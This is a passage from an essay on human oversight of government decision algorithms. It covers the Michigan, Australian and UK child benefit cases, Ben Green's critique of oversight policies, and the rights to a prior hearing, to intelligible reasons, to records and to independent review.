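The Act's recitals also exclude software that only carries out rules written entirely by people, a limit that matters more for the scandals in Michigan and Australia. Software that divides a year's wages by 26 would probably fall outside the Act, but Article 22 of the GDPR covers any automated processing of personal data.

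### Do oversight rules protect people or software?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examines 41 policies that require human oversight and argues that people generally cannot do what the policies ask of them. They accept wrong answers and override right ones, and explanations of the answers do not reliably help. Green also argues that the policies make flawed systems look acceptable. An agency can buy software that is too inaccurate to decide alone, promise that an official will check its output, and blame that official when something goes wrong.

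Green proposes shifting the burden of proof to agencies. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that its planned form of oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it.

Johannes Walter, an economist quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, objects that too many people see human oversight as a "panacea". *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (2025) argues that regulators cannot easily use traditional compliance tests to check whether oversight is effective.

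Green's second criticism fits the child benefit suspensions. His first goes too far if it means reviewers achieve nothing. Michigan's investigators let many false accusations through, but the state later reversed a much smaller share of their findings than of the computer's. The two groups of cases may have differed, but the gap suggests review prevented some errors. Staff at the American child abuse hotline were less likely to follow scores when a fault had corrupted them.

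Keeping a person involved has other benefits, even if she misses some errors. She can hear facts that are not in the data, and claimants have somebody to write to. Oversight rules also give courts something to enforce. After a lawsuit, Michigan agreed in 2017 to have a person review every fraud allegation, and claimants could go back to court if they believed the state had broken the agreement.

Both positions are compatible with measuring how well oversight works. An agency could place 100 flags it knows are wrong in its reviewers' ordinary queue and count how many they reject, while making sure that no real claimant is harmed if reviewers accept a wrong flag. Rejecting 80 would give the agency some evidence that the review is a safeguard, but if reviewers reject only 15, the agency should stop calling it a safeguard.

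### What contesting an answer requires

The person affected needs to hear about the decision before it takes effect, so that she can point out any mistake in time. As Gilman recalls, the US Supreme Court held in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) that welfare recipients are entitled to a hearing before the government cuts off their benefits. An agency may keep paying fraudsters while it waits, but for child benefit this would have cost little. If each of the roughly 9,300 ineligible parents had one child, an extra month of payments would have cost about £1.1 million, less than 2% of the £60 million that HMRC says the exercise saved.

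She also needs reasons she can test. In February 2025, in a case about the scoring company Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the CJEU ruled that a complicated formula is not an adequate explanation. A company has to explain in plain terms which personal data it used and how. Showing how different data would have changed the result may be enough. A claimant told "we would not have flagged you if your declared income had been £400 higher" can look for the payslip that accounts for the difference. Companies can ask a court or regulator to protect trade secrets, but they cannot simply refuse to answer.

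Health organisations in Britain also have a legal duty to be open with patients after harm. *Algorithmic Opacity, Clinical Justification, and the Duty of Candour in AI-Assisted Care* points out that opaque software makes this duty harder to fulfil. The hospital can still tell a patient what the software displayed, how often such answers are wrong, and why the doctor accepted this one.

Responsibility for a wrong automated answer can be traced only if somebody kept a record. A useful record would include the input data, the software's version and threshold, what appeared on the screen, and what the user decided. According to Sánchez, Sokol recommends that clinicians record why they accepted or rejected an automated answer, giving a reason other than the fact that the software produced it. Clyde & Co advise doctors who consult a chatbot to note the prompt as well. Many organisations ask for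 a written reason only when staff reject an answer, which makes accepting it easier. Requiring a reason for both would remove that bias. It would also add paperwork, and busy staff may start pasting in the same sentence each time.

Finally, the case has to reach a reviewer who has enough time. If a proper review took 40 minutes, HMRC would have needed about 95 people, each spending 35 hours solely on reviews, to handle the 5,000 enquiries of its busiest week. An agency with only 20 such people should raise its threshold so that it sends out fewer letters.

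The reviewer also needs authority and independence. In Michigan, agency managers complained about judges who criticised MiDAS in their rulings, and a senior official of the hearings system then pressured those judges, according to press reports that Gilman cites. Even a judge who resists such pressure can normally decide only the case in front of her. Gilman therefore argues that individual hearings are a poor remedy for a fault that affects thousands of people, most of whom never appeal. Centrelink kept averaging other people's income for more than two years after tribunal members first rejected the method. A reviewer who finds such an error needs the power to make the agency check for it in all its other files.
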